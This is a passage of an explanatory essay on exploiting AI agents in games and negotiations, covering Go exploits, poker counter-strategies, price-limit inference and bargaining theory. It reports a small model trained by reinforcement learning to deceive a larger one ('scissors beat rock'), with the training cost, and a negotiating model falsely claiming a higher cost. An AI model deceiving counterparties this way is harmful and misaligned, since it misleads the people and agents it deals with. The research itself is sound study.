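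A month later Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone head start (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式：“装弱智”*, 2026). His remark is not a test of any particular version, but it fits the earlier results. The best human needed a two-stone head start when playing ordinary Go, while a player who knew the weakness of an earlier KataGo could give it a nine-stone head start.

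### A small language model that learned to exploit a larger one

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025), the attacker could learn about its opponent only by playing against it, whereas the attackers in Go could consult KataGo's network. The researchers trained the attacker, Alibaba's small Qwen-2.5-7B model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. Its opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model, set to low reasoning effort and frozen so that it couldn't adapt.

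The game Trust-and-Split has ten rounds, and in each one two players divide ten coins. Each player gets a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both say how many coins they want. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players get coins in proportion to their claims.

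If both players are honest and let the winning hand take all ten coins, the player holding it gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so both average 50 points a round. If both always claim all ten coins, they get five each. Five coins are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so each player averages 27.5 points a round.

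After about 50 training steps (about 3,200 games, at 64 per step), the small model began to exploit the large one, GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept growing. In one trick, the small model held scissors against rock, insisted that scissors beat rock, and told GPT-OSS-120B to claim less. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this and spent its reasoning on arithmetic. A player who falls for the lie completely loses 100 points, while the liar gains only 10. In poker the winner would collect the whole loss, but here the other 90 points go to no one.

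The same training worked on GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that the researchers could access only through a paid interface. Exploitation began after about 150 steps, and the run took 56 hours on one graphics processor and cost about 300 dollars in fees. They ran this test only once. Both targets were 2025 models at low reasoning effort, and a model that stopped to check the rules would have caught the lie about scissors. The 50 steps are therefore weak evidence of how long a stronger negotiator would resist exploitation.

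### Agents that the same attack could not exploit

Piche and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens an action according to its advantage, which is how much better the agent did than it would normally expect to do. Advantage Alignment strengthens the action in round $t$ according to

$$A^1_t+\beta\gamma A^2_t\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k,$$

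where $A^1$ is the agent's own advantage, $A^2$ is the other player's, $\beta$ sets how much the extra term matters, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives older rounds less weight. If the agent has been doing well, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that also help the other player. If it has been doing badly, the sum is negative, and training favours actions that hurt the other player. The agents learn something like tit-for-tat: they cooperate, retaliate against greed, and cooperate again once it stops.

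The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators learned by maximising the two players' combined payoff, and the greedy agents learned by maximising only their own.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
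| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy agent, a cooperator loses almost two thirds of its points, but an Advantage Alignment agent loses much less. When Piche and colleagues trained a new attacker against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, it could not exploit them and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned more points. An opponent who works out this policy learns mainly that it will score higher by cooperating than by being greedy.

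The method gave similar results in two other games. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents cooperated with cooperators and lost out to constant defectors only in the first round. Mutual cooperation earned each player 3 points and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector earned 5 and the other player 0. In a game of dividing hats, books and balls with known values, the agents averaged about 110 points when playing each other, compared with 82.5 for greedy agents.

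The results are still fragile. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. When the researchers tried the method on a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down into malformed text. The finished agents were also tested against only one kind of attack, and its failure proves no more than the failed searches in chess and poker did. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is hard even to define in general-sum games.

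### Inferring a price limit from offers

A counterparty in a negotiation may care less about the agent's policy than about the price limit behind it. In *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, Barkha Rani tests how well an observer can infer that limit from the offers alone. Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which the buyer's offer in round $t$ of $T$ is

$$o_t=b+(\theta-b)\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

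Here $b$ is a base offer, $\theta$ is the secret limit, and $\alpha$ controls how the concessions are spread over time. The limits ranged from 2,000 to 8,000 dollars.

Three standard machine-learning programs, trained on past negotiations, predicted the limit in new ones. Their predictions were within 300 dollars, or 5 per cent of the range, 82 to 83 per cent of the time. Always guessing the middle of the range would be that close about 10 per cent of the time.

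If the formula is public, no training is needed. Suppose the counterparty knows that the base offer is 2,000 dollars, that there are ten rounds, and that concessions are linear, so $\alpha=1$. A second-round offer of 2,200 then gives

$$\theta=2{,}000+(2{,}200-2{,}000)\cdot\frac{10}{2}=3{,}000.$$

The limit is exactly 3,000 dollars. In fact the first offer, 2,100, had already revealed it.

How much this disclosure adds depends on which part of the formula was secret. If the counterparty doesn't know $\alpha$, an offer of 2,200 in round two could mean a limit of 3,000 (if $\alpha=1$) or 7,000 (if $\alpha=2$). The counterparty can tell which from the first offer, which would be 2,100 if $\alpha=1$ and 2,050 if $\alpha=2$. Hiding $\alpha$ therefore protects the buyer's limit for only one more round, and hiding the base offer as well adds another.

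Hiding the number of rounds protects the buyer for longer. Linear offers of 2,100, 2,200 and 2,300 fit a limit of 3,000 with ten rounds, but also a limit of 4,000 with twenty, and a counterparty can't tell which from the offers until the shorter schedule runs out. Before then, it would have to learn the deadline some other way, for example from the agent's past negotiations.

### Hiding the limit with noise

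Rani's defence adds random noise to each offer. The noise shrinks over the rounds, and a final step lowers any offer above the buyer's limit. The defence made the programs' guesses much worse.

| Inference program | Correct without noise | Correct with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |

The noise hid the buyer's limit from the programs, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 97.0 to 90.4 per cent. Rani also reports a slight gain in "Nash surplus", from 0.890 to 0.908, but this measure is the final price divided by the buyer's limit, so a buyer with a limit of 5,000 dollars would pay 4,540 instead of 4,450. At the highest noise level Rani tried, the ratio rose to 0.954, which means the buyer saved less than 5 per cent of the limit.

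The protection is also probably weaker than the table suggests, because the three programs had trained only on offers without noise. Rani tested a neural network that adapted to the noise, and it was right 34.1 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for the ordinary network. But the random forest was right 40.2 per cent of the time without adapting, so the adaptive network was not the strongest attacker in the paper.

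All the attackers were also passive observers of simulated negotiations. A real seller can turn down the early offers and wait for the later ones, which contain less noise. By the last round, the formula has raised the offer to the buyer's limit. Random noise then pushes it above the limit half the time, and the final step lowers those offers to exactly the limit. A seller who reaches the last round and knows the method therefore has an even chance of seeing the buyer's exact limit.

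Rani acknowledges that the cap can leak the buyer's limit and recommends a public ceiling instead. But if the ceiling is above that limit, noise could produce an offer the buyer can't afford.

The paper's formal guarantee assumes such a public ceiling, although the experiments used the secret limit. The guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which bounds how much an observer can learn. For any two nearby limits $\theta$ and $\theta'$, and any set $S$ of possible offer sequences,

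$$\Pr[S\mid\theta]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[S\mid\theta']+\delta.$$

If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are close to zero, the two limits produce almost the same offers, so an observer can hardly tell which limit is in use. But the paper's formula and settings give an $\varepsilon$ of 20 for the last round alone. That allows some offers to be about 485 million times as likely under one limit as under the other, which is no protection in practice. Rani accepts that $\varepsilon$ may be large and relies on the experiments instead.

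Noise helps against a counterparty who knows the formula, but it helps less with each offer. If the agent in the linear example adds noise with a standard deviation of 50 dollars to every offer, the first offer gives an estimate of the limit with a standard error of 500 dollars, because the counterparty has to multiply the concession, including the noise, by ten. After five offers, the counterparty can fit the known line through all of them and reduce the error to about 67 dollars. A counterparty who also had to work out the line would need more offers or a record of earlier deals.

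### When disclosure adds much and when it adds little

Disclosure helps a counterparty most when it would otherwise meet the policy only a few times. A seller who will face a buying agent once can't play 3,200 practice games against it, but could skip that search if the policy were published. Meetings with different users of the same agent all count as meetings with the policy. If a million people use the same agent, a large retailer deals with its policy all day, even though each customer buys only one refrigerator.

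The cost of practicing against an agent also matters. The fees for attacking GPT-5 nano came to about 300 dollars, so an exploit worth 5 dollars per deal would cover them after 60 deals. A developer who offers the agent through a cheap public interface has already given counterparties most of what they need to find such an exploit. If the developer uses the agent only in real negotiations, counterparties have to experiment with their own money, and publishing the policy would remove that obstacle. Secrecy also loses much of its value if a similar model is public, as FineArt's owners found.

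A counterparty can learn a buyer's price limit from even a single meeting. If the buyer uses a deterministic formula, disclosing it can let the counterparty calculate the exact limit from the first offer. Disclosure adds little once the counterparty has a few thousand past negotiations to learn from, as Rani's programs did.

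## Profiting from weak opponents without becoming exploitable

An equilibrium policy is safe to publish in a two-player zero-sum game, but it isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so it often wins little from weak players. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the difference in limit hold'em. A near-equilibrium policy won 93 milliblinds a hand from A60, an experimental bot with enormous weaknesses. A policy built to exploit A60 won 2,170.

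That second policy then lost to each of the seven other programs in the test, by between 305 and 701 milliblinds a hand, although none of them was built to beat it. An agent that deviates from equilibrium to exploit an opponent usually becomes exploitable itself, and how much it risks for a given profit depends on how it deviates.

### Two policies with the same risk

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 0.25 points a round. But an opponent who finds out will play scissors and win every time, so the exploitability of this policy is 1. Playing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, but it gains nothing on average against the original opponent.

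Suppose the agent's owner will accept an exploitability of 0.1. One compromise is to play paper with probability 0.1 in each round and otherwise choose among the three moves at random. The agent then plays paper 40 per cent of the time and the other moves 30 per cent each. It gains a tenth of 0.25, or 0.025 points a round on average. An informed opponent plays scissors and wins an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round.

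The agent can do twice as well by playing paper with probability 0.433, rock with 0.333 and scissors with 0.233. Against this opponent, paper earns 0.25 on average, rock breaks even and scissors loses 0.25, so the gain is

$$0.433\cdot0.25+0.333\cdot0-0.233\cdot0.25=0.05.$$

An informed opponent can still win only 0.1, either with scissors (0.433 − 0.333) or with paper (0.333 − 0.233).

The coin-tossing agent plays more paper by cutting both rock and scissors, although only scissors was losing points. The better policy cuts only scissors. That gives an informed opponent a second profitable reply, paper, but the opponent can't play both replies in the same round, so the worst case is no worse.

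### Restricted responses

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced the term "ε-safe" for policies that can lose at most ε compared with a safe value. Ideally, the agent would play the ε-safe policy that earns the most against its model of the opponent. This policy is easy to find in rock-paper-scissors, but Johanson and colleagues considered calculating it directly infeasible even for games of moderate size.

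They obtained such policies by changing the game. Before each hand, a random draw makes the opponent follow the model with probability $p$ and otherwise lets it play however it likes. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as two copies of the game, where only the opponent knows which copy they are playing. The agent's equilibrium policy in the altered game is its restricted response, or "restricted Nash response" in the original paper.

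An agent might want this if it has studied an old version of a rival program and expects the new version to play 75 per cent of hands the same way. If $m$ is the model, a restricted response is a policy $x$ that maximises

$$p\,u(x,m)+(1-p)\min_{y}u(x,y).$$

The first term rewards profit against the model, and the second penalises exploitability. At $p=0$ the result is an equilibrium policy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model.

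Against the opponent who plays rock half the time, the restricted response is to play the three moves equally when $p$ is below 2/3. When $p$ is between 2/3 and 8/9, the restricted response is to play paper two thirds of the time, rock one third and scissors never. This gains 0.167 points a round, two thirds of the best response's gain, with an exploitability of 0.333, one third of the best response's. Above 8/9, the restricted response is to always play paper. At exactly 2/3, many responses are equally good, including the policy that gained 0.05.

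Johanson and colleagues proved that no other policy offers a better deal at the same level of risk. Let $\varepsilon$ be the exploitability of a restricted response $x$, and let $x'$ be any policy that is no more exploitable. Since $x$ maximises the expression above,

$$p\,u(x,m)+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon)\;\ge\;p\,u(x',m)+(1-p)(v-\varepsilon).$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms cancel, leaving $u(x,m)\ge u(x',m)$ whenever $p>0$. So $x$ earns at least as much against the model as any equally safe policy.

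The researchers then used models based on millions of observed hands to build a best response and a restricted response to each of seven poker bots in a simplified version of limit hold'em. For the restricted responses, they chose $p$ to keep exploitability near 100 milliblinds per hand in the simplified game. The table shows winnings in the full game in milliblinds per hand. The averages cover matches against all seven bots and the near-equilibrium policy, which itself averaged 56.

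| Target | Near-equilibrium policy against target | Best response against target | Restricted response against target | Best response, average | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 | −129 | 43 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 | −14 | 57 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 | −142 | 78 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 | −148 | 46 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 | 3 | 59 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 | −11 | 58 |
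| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 | 2 | 54 |

The restricted responses won nearly as much as the best responses against the bots closest to equilibrium. Against A60 and A80, they won little more than a quarter as much as the best responses, but still several times what the near-equilibrium policy won. The best responses played poorly against bots they weren't built for, and even A60 beat all six that were built for other bots.

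Johanson and colleagues also tested a program that switches among four counter-strategies during a match, depending on which is winning. It played two competition bots that none of the four was built to counter. It won more than the near-equilibrium policy did when the four were restricted responses, but did badly when they were best responses.

The limit of 100 milliblinds applies only in the simplified game. In real hold'em, where exploitability can be much higher, these restricted responses have no proven limit on their losses.

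### Trusting the model only where there is data

With a single value of $p$, an agent relies equally on every part of its model, even though after watching an opponent for 10,000 hands it will have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. Johanson and Bowling (2009) found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that restricted responses can fail badly for this reason.

The opponent was an over-aggressive bot that could lose 28 milliblinds a hand in the simplified game. With fewer than 100,000 hands of data, increasing $p$ made the responses more exploitable and also less profitable against the actual bot. A million hands of the bot playing against itself didn't help either. Many situations never came up in those games, and the model assumed that the bot would call in them. The method worked well only when the data came from games against a player that raised at random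 and never folded, which forced the bot into situations it would normally avoid.

Johanson and Bowling's solution is to give each situation its own probability. If the agent has seen the opponent act $n$ times in a situation, one of their formulas is

$$p(n)=p_{\max}\,\frac{n}{s+n},$$

where $s$ controls how quickly trust grows. With $s=1$ and $p_{\max}=1$, the opponent has to follow the model half the time after one observation and 90 per cent of the time after nine. In a situation the agent has never seen, the opponent plays freely, so the calculation prepares for the worst. They call the resulting policy a data-biased response.

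The formula also has a Bayesian justification. An agent could use the data to update a prior belief about how the opponent plays, but it may have no good reason to choose one prior over another. With $p_{\max}=1$, the data-biased response gets the best worst-case result over a family of priors, each carrying no more weight than $s$ observations in any situation.

Data-biased responses gained slightly against the over-aggressive bot after as few as 100 observed hands, and they made some use of data from the bot's games against itself. A version that reaches full trust after ten observations also stopped losing profit when the researchers raised $p_{\max}$. But the agent still has to choose $p_{\max}$, and it can't tell from the formula in advance how exploitable the resulting policy will be.

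### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A more cautious agent could risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given it. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, show that some methods can exploit an opponent without putting the value of the game at risk, disproving their own earlier conjecture that none could. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain and extend Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms.

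The agent can profit without becoming exploitable if the opponent gives it a "gift", which means playing a policy that isn't a best response to one of the agent's equilibrium policies. The agent can then play that equilibrium policy and earn more than the value of the game without any risk.

Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every move ties on average against the equilibrium policy. The agent can profit from an opponent who always plays rock only by taking a risk. Suppose we add a fourth move, "forfeit", which loses 1 point to each of the other three. An opponent who forfeits against an equilibrium player gives away a point.

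The agent keeps a running allowance $k$, starting at zero, and may play a policy only if its exploitability is no greater than $k$. After round $t$, in which the agent's policy was $x_t$ and the opponent's move was $a_t$, the allowance becomes

$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(x_t,a_t)-v.$$

If the opponent forfeits in the first round, $k$ rises to 1. The agent can then play paper with certainty for one round, which has an exploitability of 1. If the opponent plays rock, $k$ rises to 2 and the agent can continue. If the opponent plays scissors, $k$ and the agent's exploitability both return to zero, so an opponent who forfeited as bait only wins back the point it gave up.

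The allowance $k$ equals the agent's total expected winnings above the value of the game, $v$, given the opponent's moves so far. It can't become negative, because the agent never plays a policy that could lose more than $k$. So the agent finishes every match with an expected payoff of at least $v$ per round, even if the opponent knows the rule and the current allowance.

Hidden cards make gifts harder to measure. Jeary and Turrini's version requires the opponent's cards to be revealed after each hand. It then finds the best policy consistent with those cards and the opponent's observed actions, and credits the agent only with what even that policy would have lost. But players usually don't show their cards after a fold. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) studies how an agent can learn when folds hide cards, with a fixed limit on how far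 the worst-case payoff may fall for any policy it plays, including those it plays only to gather information.

McCracken and Bowling's earlier method also adjusts the agent's allowance during play, but it adds a small amount each round, such as $\beta/t$ in round $t$, so the agent can start exploiting an opponent that hasn't given it a gift, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The average addition per round approaches zero as the match gets longer, but with $\beta=1$ the additions total about 7.5 points over the first 1,000 rounds. In a match of fixed length, an informed opponent may be able to win some of that total.

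The algorithms of Ganzfried and Sandholm need an exact equilibrium policy to fall back on, which no one has for a game as large as no-limit hold'em. Jeary and Turrini make the method work with an approximate policy by replacing the value of the game with that policy's worst-case payoff. The guarantee can then be no better than that worst case. Local best response won about four big blinds a hand from Slumbot, so the guarantee for an agent starting from Slumbot's policy would allow losses at least that large.

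### CS-RNR

If gifts are rare, an agent using Ganzfried and Sandholm's method has to wait for them. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) instead lets the agent risk a fixed amount in every hand. In its method, CS-RNR ("confidence-scheduled restricted responses"), the user sets a budget for exploitability, and the agent checks every policy against the budget before playing it.

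The main test game is Leduc hold'em, which has two betting rounds and a deck of six cards in three ranks. Each player gets one card, and one public card appears between the rounds. The agent starts with a near-equilibrium policy and counts how often the opponent takes each action. It sorts situations into 12 groups, such as those where the opponent holds a particular card and faces a raise. When it can't see the opponent's card, it divides the observation among the cards the opponent might hold.

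At scheduled points in the match, the agent computes a confidence interval for each of the opponent's action rates. It treats a rate as a mistake only if the whole interval is more than 10 percentage points away from the equilibrium rate. Under the paper's statistical assumptions, the intervals are wide enough to keep the chance of any false alarm during the match to at most 5 per cent against an opponent whose strategy doesn't change, however often the agent checks.

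Suppose an equilibrium player would raise 20 per cent of the time in one group of situations, and this opponent has raised 60 times out of 100. With 100 observations, the paper's formula gives an interval of about 23 points either side of the observed rate, from 37 to 83 per cent. The whole interval lies above the 30 per cent threshold, so the agent treats the raises as a mistake. If the opponent had raised 50 times, the interval would have started at 27 per cent and the agent would have ignored the difference.

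The agent then builds a cautious model of the opponent. For each confirmed mistake, it uses the end of the interval closest to equilibrium, here 37 per cent, which means assuming the opponent raises 17 percentage points too often. It adds those 17 points to the equilibrium probability of raising in every situation in the group and lowers the probabilities of the other actions to match. It assumes equilibrium play everywhere else.

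Next, the agent computes a restricted response to this model, assuming the opponent follows it with probability $p$ at each decision. The possible values of $p$ are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the agent can raise $p$ by at most two steps at a time.

Before playing a candidate policy $x$, the agent computes a best response to it in the original game. This gives the candidate's exploitability, which Li and Huang call its certificate, $B(x)$.

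If $B(x)$ is over the budget, the agent discards the candidate and keeps a policy that passed, trying lower values of $p$ if necessary. It returns to near-equilibrium play if nothing else passes or no confirmed mistakes remain. Once a candidate passes, the agent plays that policy unchanged until the next scheduled check.

### What the certificate proves

The proof is short. Because the game is zero-sum, a best response to $x$ is also the reply that hurts the agent most, and it leaves the agent with $v-B(x)$. So for every opponent policy $y$,

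$$u(x,y)\ge\min_{y'}u(x,y')=v-B(x).$$

Because the agent plays only policies with $B(x)$ within the budget, its expected payoff is at least $v$ minus the budget, both in each hand and on average over any number of hands. Li and Huang compute the value of the game approximately, so strictly, the possible error in that value must be added to the budget.

This argument doesn't use the opponent model, so a bad model can reduce the agent's profit but can't push its expected loss above the budget. The proof also covers an opponent who chooses a new policy for every hand after reading the agent's current policy and internal state, including its counts and the current value of $p$. The agent could publish both before each deal, as long as it kept its card and its random draws during the hand secret.

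This guarantee is weaker than Ganzfried and Sandholm's over a long match. If an agent's budget is 0.15 chips a hand, an informed opponent could in principle win up to 120 chips more than its game value over 800 hands, while an agent that risks only gifts will on average do no worse than its own game value.

CS-RNR's guarantee rests on a certificate that the agent computes for the policy it actually plays. Li and Huang call it the first method of exploiting opponents with such a guarantee, but Jeary and Turrini's algorithm also computes a candidate policy's exploitability and plays the policy only if the current allowance covers that exploitability. CS-RNR's main advance is finding more profitable candidates for a given allowance, by combining cautious statistics with restricted responses. Jeary and Turrini's algorithm considers only a full best response to its model of the opponent, and that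 response is often too exploitable for the allowance to cover.

### Results in Leduc hold'em

Li and Huang tested CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand. Half of the opponents played an equilibrium policy except for one or two blunders, such as folding the best possible hand. The other half deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game, for example by calling too often. CS-RNR played ten 800-hand matches against each opponent.

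The table shows the average gain, in chips per hand, over the near-equilibrium policy in the last fifth of the match. The researchers calculated these gains exactly from the policies, so luck with the cards affects them only through what the agent learned.

| Method | Gain | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response with the opponent's policy known | 1.169 | 24 | 6.11 |
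| Best response once test hands prove profitable | 0.034 | 11 | no limit set |
| Simple mixing, half best response to the model | 0.227 | 13 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 13 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 13 | 0.1496 |

CS-RNR earned about 18 per cent of what it could have won by knowing each opponent's policy and ignoring its own risk. It earned six times as much as the cautious method in the second row, which waits for proof of profit before playing a full best response. The cautious method lost money overall to three opponents because it kept spending money on inconclusive test hands.

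Simple mixing earned slightly more than CS-RNR but was more than 13 times over the budget. It has the same problem as the coin-tosser in rock-paper-scissors, but more severely. A best response can be extreme even when the opponent is nearly perfect. Against someone who plays rock 34 per cent of the time and the other moves 33 per cent each, the best response is to always play paper, which gains 0.01 and has an exploitability of 1. In Leduc, the exact best response to the mildest opponent gained very little and had an exploitability of 3.01.

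CS-RNR has a smaller advantage over a restricted response with a fixed $p$. With $p=0.5$, the restricted response earned 92 per cent as much as CS-RNR and also stayed within the budget. But fixing $p$ doesn't guarantee this. On a smaller set of six opponents, $p=0.7$ produced an exploitability of 0.248, well over the budget. The agent can avoid this with an extra calculation that takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, compared with 6.6 seconds to compute the restricted response.

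A larger budget brings more profit. Doubling it from 0.15 to 0.30 raised CS-RNR's gain from 0.160 to 0.234 chips a hand against the same six opponents.

### Opponents that bait and then punish

An opponent who knows that the agent adapts can make mistakes on purpose, wait for the agent to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment. Li and Huang tested this attack against CS-RNR and against a version with no budget, which plays a full best response to the same model.

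The baiting opponent began by making large, consistent errors, then switched to a best response once the agent had changed its policy. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match. Without the budget, the agent lost 1.25 chips a hand on average and as much as 3.24 in a single hand.

Another opponent read the agent's policy before every hand and played a best response to it. The agent's worst expected loss in any hand was 0.0633 chips, exactly the amount on its certificate. The version without a budget lost 1.79 chips a hand, 128 times as much as CS-RNR. Against a third opponent, which played an equilibrium policy for 400 hands before starting to make mistakes, CS-RNR stayed near equilibrium and lost little.

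None of the 12,000 hands broke the guarantee, nor did any of 24,000 more in Liar's Dice and a larger version of Leduc. Since the guarantee is a theorem, these audits mainly test whether the program implements it correctly. The comparison without a budget is more informative because it shows how much an adapting agent can lose to an opponent who understands it.

Many learning agents don't have such a limit. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) trains a poker agent to study earlier hands and exploit weak play. The agent can exploit types of opponents it hasn't trained against, and it does no worse against equilibrium players. But its results against equilibrium players don't show whether it can be exploited, because those players don't try to exploit their opponents.

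Disclosure can still cost a CS-RNR agent its extra profit, if a counterparty who reads the method notices its own mistakes and corrects them.

### Where the method stops working

The agent can certify a policy only if it can compute exactly how exploitable the policy is. Leduc has 288 decision points, counting situations a player can't tell apart as one. In limit hold'em, an exact exploitability calculation took 76 days of processor time. For no-limit hold'em, researchers have only lower bounds, which can't certify a policy. Li and Huang leave safe approximations for larger games to future work.

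Computing restricted responses in large games is more feasible. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) introduces a method that computes them during play by looking only a limited distance ahead. Existing methods didn't work with limited look-ahead, and the new one did better than earlier methods against Slumbot. An agent could use it to find promising candidates in no-limit hold'em, but would still have no way to certify them.

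Even in small games, an agent needs many observations to find an opponent's mistakes. If an equilibrium player takes some action 10 per cent of the time and the opponent takes it 28 per cent of the time, the agent needs about 1,000 observations to confirm the difference. An 800-hand match provides only 40 to 155 in each group of situations. With a detector suited to longer matches, CS-RNR acted against 1 of the 12 slightly-off opponents in 800 hands, 5 in 2,400 hands and 7 in 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, with five ranks instead of three, it acted against 0, 1 and 4.

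Large mistakes can also escape notice if they are rare. Three opponents in the larger game made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips a hand to a player who knew about them. CS-RNR won nothing from these blunders in 800 hands because the situations where they occurred were too rare.

The budget limits expected losses, but actual results depend on the cards. A player in Leduc can lose 13 chips in one hand, so an agent with a budget of 0.15 can easily have a losing session. The agent may also choose a policy within the budget that is unprofitable. This happened against two opponents in the 5,000-hand matches, although the average loss was only about 0.002 chips a hand.

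The proof also requires two players with opposed interests. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) extends restricted responses to general-sum games and games with more than two players. But a certificate like CS-RNR's needs a value of the game to measure losses against, and the most a buyer or seller can guarantee may be zero.

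## What a known price limit costs in bargaining

A counterparty who knows the agent's price limit can take almost the whole surplus without proposing a price the agent should refuse, because a buyer or seller may be unable to guarantee itself any gain.

*Used Car Salesbots?*, by Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone, Vaishak Belle and Shay Cohen, begins with a rice sale. The seller would accept as little as 1 dollar and the buyer would pay up to 2, because those are the prices each could get on the open market. Splitting the 1 dollar surplus evenly gives a price of 1.50.

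Now suppose the buyer knows the seller's limit and can make one offer, which the seller can only accept or reject. The buyer offers 1.01. The seller gains a cent by accepting and nothing by refusing, so a seller who cares only about money accepts, and the buyer keeps 99 cents of the surplus.

Knowing the seller's limit helps the buyer only if the buyer also makes the final offer. If the seller makes the final offer, the buyer can only accept or reject it, and will accept any price below 2 dollars whatever the seller's limit is.

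### What secrecy is worth, and what it costs

Suppose the buyer makes the final offer but knows only that the seller's limit is somewhere between 1 and 2 dollars, with every amount equally likely. The seller accepts an offer of $p$ with probability $p-1$, so the buyer's expected gain is

$$(2-p)(p-1),$$

which is largest at 1.50. A seller with a limit of 1 dollar now gains 50 cents instead of one. But a seller with a limit of 1.70 turns the offer down, and 30 cents of surplus go to nobody. The table averages over all the sellers the buyer might meet, ignoring the odd cent.

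| | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Surplus lost in failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer knows the limit | 50 cents | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer doesn't know the limit | 25 cents | 12.5 cents | 12.5 cents |

Secrecy earns the average seller 12.5 cents and costs the buyer 25. The difference disappears in deals that should have happened.

Research on longer negotiations supports the same conclusion. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite papers from the 1980s, by William Samuelson and by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, which predict that if only one side knows both limits, it takes most of the surplus. It can do this by making take-it-or-leave-it offers, or by delaying to signal that its own limit is tough.

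When both sides hide their limits, they can miss deals even if neither can make a final offer. Suppose each limit is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 dollars. Both sides name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this game in 1983. In its best-known equilibrium, a buyer with limit $v$ bids $\tfrac{2}{3}v+8\tfrac{1}{3}$ and a seller with limit $c$ asks for $\tfrac{2}{3}c+25$. So a buyer with a limit of 60 bids 48.33, a seller with a limit of 40 asks for 51.67, and they miss a deal worth 20 dollars. The two sides trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 dollars above the seller's, and on average they lose about 16 per cent of the possible gains.

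In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if the two ranges of possible limits overlap, every procedure must miss some worthwhile deals, make someone trade at a loss, or bring in money from outside. Getting honest answers about the limits requires rewarding honesty, and the necessary rewards add up to more than the surplus. In the example with limits from 0 to 100, no procedure does better on average than the halfway rule.

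Language models miss deals this way too. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) describes a negotiation between a Claude Sonnet 5 seller with a limit of 22.40 and a GPT-5.1 buyer with a limit of 26.60. The buyer offered 23.30, then 25, then 26. Each offer would have given the seller a profit, but each time the seller claimed that its cost was higher, and they ended without a deal.

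The same researchers tested ten models in negotiations where a profitable price always existed. In one condition the agents knew only that such a price existed, and in another they knew both sides' exact limits. With four messages per negotiation, GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal 70 per cent of the time in the first condition and 93 per cent in the second. With six messages, Grok 4.7 agents reached a deal 80 and 100 per cent of the time. Knowing the exact limits helped most when the surplus was small. All six pairings of different models then scored higher with exact limits, on a scale that counts both whether the agents agree and how evenly they split the surplus.

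Knowing the limits can also prevent deals. In one of the paper's other games, three buyers and three sellers each name a single price and can't revise it. When the agents knew everyone's exact limit, rather than only whose was higher or lower, sellers asked for more and most buyers offered less. As a result, many offers no longer reached the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 95 per cent of the possible gains without the exact limits and 64 per cent with them.

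### A counterparty that uses everything it learns

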